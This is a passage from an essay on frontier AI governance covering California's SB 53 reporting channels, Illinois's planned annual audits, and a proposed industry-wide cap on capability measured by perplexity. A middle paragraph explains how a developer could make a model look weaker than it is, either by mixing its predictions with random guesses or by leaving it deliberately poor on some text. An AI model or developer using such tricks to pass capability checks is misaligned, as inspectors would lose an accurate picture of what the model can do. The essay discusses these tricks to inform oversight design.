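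California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel. It does not offer a reward comparable to those for reporting fraud. Fraud is also easier to report than a safety risk, because it breaks a known law and leaves financial records, while an engineer who thinks a model is dangerous may have only a disputed test result. A company can satisfy the requirement with a channel that nobody trusts. Counting reports will not reveal this, since staff may report nothing because they are content or because they are afraid.

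Illinois will go further and become the first state to require large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how much the terms of an audit can matter. Factories there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors routinely reported readings just below the legal limit. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, randomly selected some factories for a different system. Auditors were assigned to these factories and received a fixed fee from a central fund, and other inspectors rechecked some of their readings. False reports of compliance fell by 80 per cent, and the factories cut their pollution.

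An AI auditor has no instrument like a pollution meter, so even an honest auditor could miss a dangerous model. But the experiment is a strong argument against letting developers choose and pay their own auditors. Without independent rechecking, an annual audit could easily become the kind of ritual Power described.

### A limit that rivals share

Anthropic justified dropping its pledge to pause by pointing to competitors. A limit that binds every leading company would remove that justification. On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise the limit only after showing adequate safeguards. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they suggested perplexity as the yardstick, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Perplexity measures how well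 a model predicts text.

A model reading a passage gives each possible next word a probability. Perplexity depends on the probabilities it gave to the *n* words that actually came next:

perplexity = 1 ÷ (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

If a model gives three successive words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their product is 1/64, the cube root of that is 1/4, and the perplexity is the reciprocal, 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so a limit on ability would prohibit models with a perplexity below a set value. Perplexity can be measured on any fresh text without human graders, and it falls smoothly as models grow, so a company could anticipate when its models would reach the limit.

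Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also thought that a limit on perplexity would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks. This can teach a model to write better programs without making it better at predicting ordinary text.

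Unlike most benchmarks, a limit would give developers a reason to make a model look weaker than it is. Suppose a developer mixes the model's predictions in equal parts with random guesses among 100,000 words. Every probability in the example roughly halves, so the perplexity doubles to about 8, but the model still ranks the words in the same order and is just as useful. An inspector with access to the model would easily spot this. It would be harder to tell whether a developer had deliberately left a model poor at predicting something like old newspapers, because nobody needs it to be good at that.

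These objections apply more to using perplexity as the only measure than to having a shared limit. A combined limit on several abilities and on computing power would be harder to evade, though companies would have more to argue about. It would also need inspectors whom rival companies trust, and rules that allow those companies to agree to hold back.

An agreed limit on AI could slow the race between companies, as a 1922 treaty slowed the race to build battleships, but companies would probably compete harder on whatever it left out. The five leading naval powers agreed to scrap many battleships, to build almost no new ones for ten years, and to limit later ones to 35,000 tons. The battleship race largely stopped for more than a decade. But the treaty allowed any number of cruisers of up to 10,000 tons, and the powers began competing to build cruisers of almost exactly that size. Italy and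 Japan secretly exceeded that limit.
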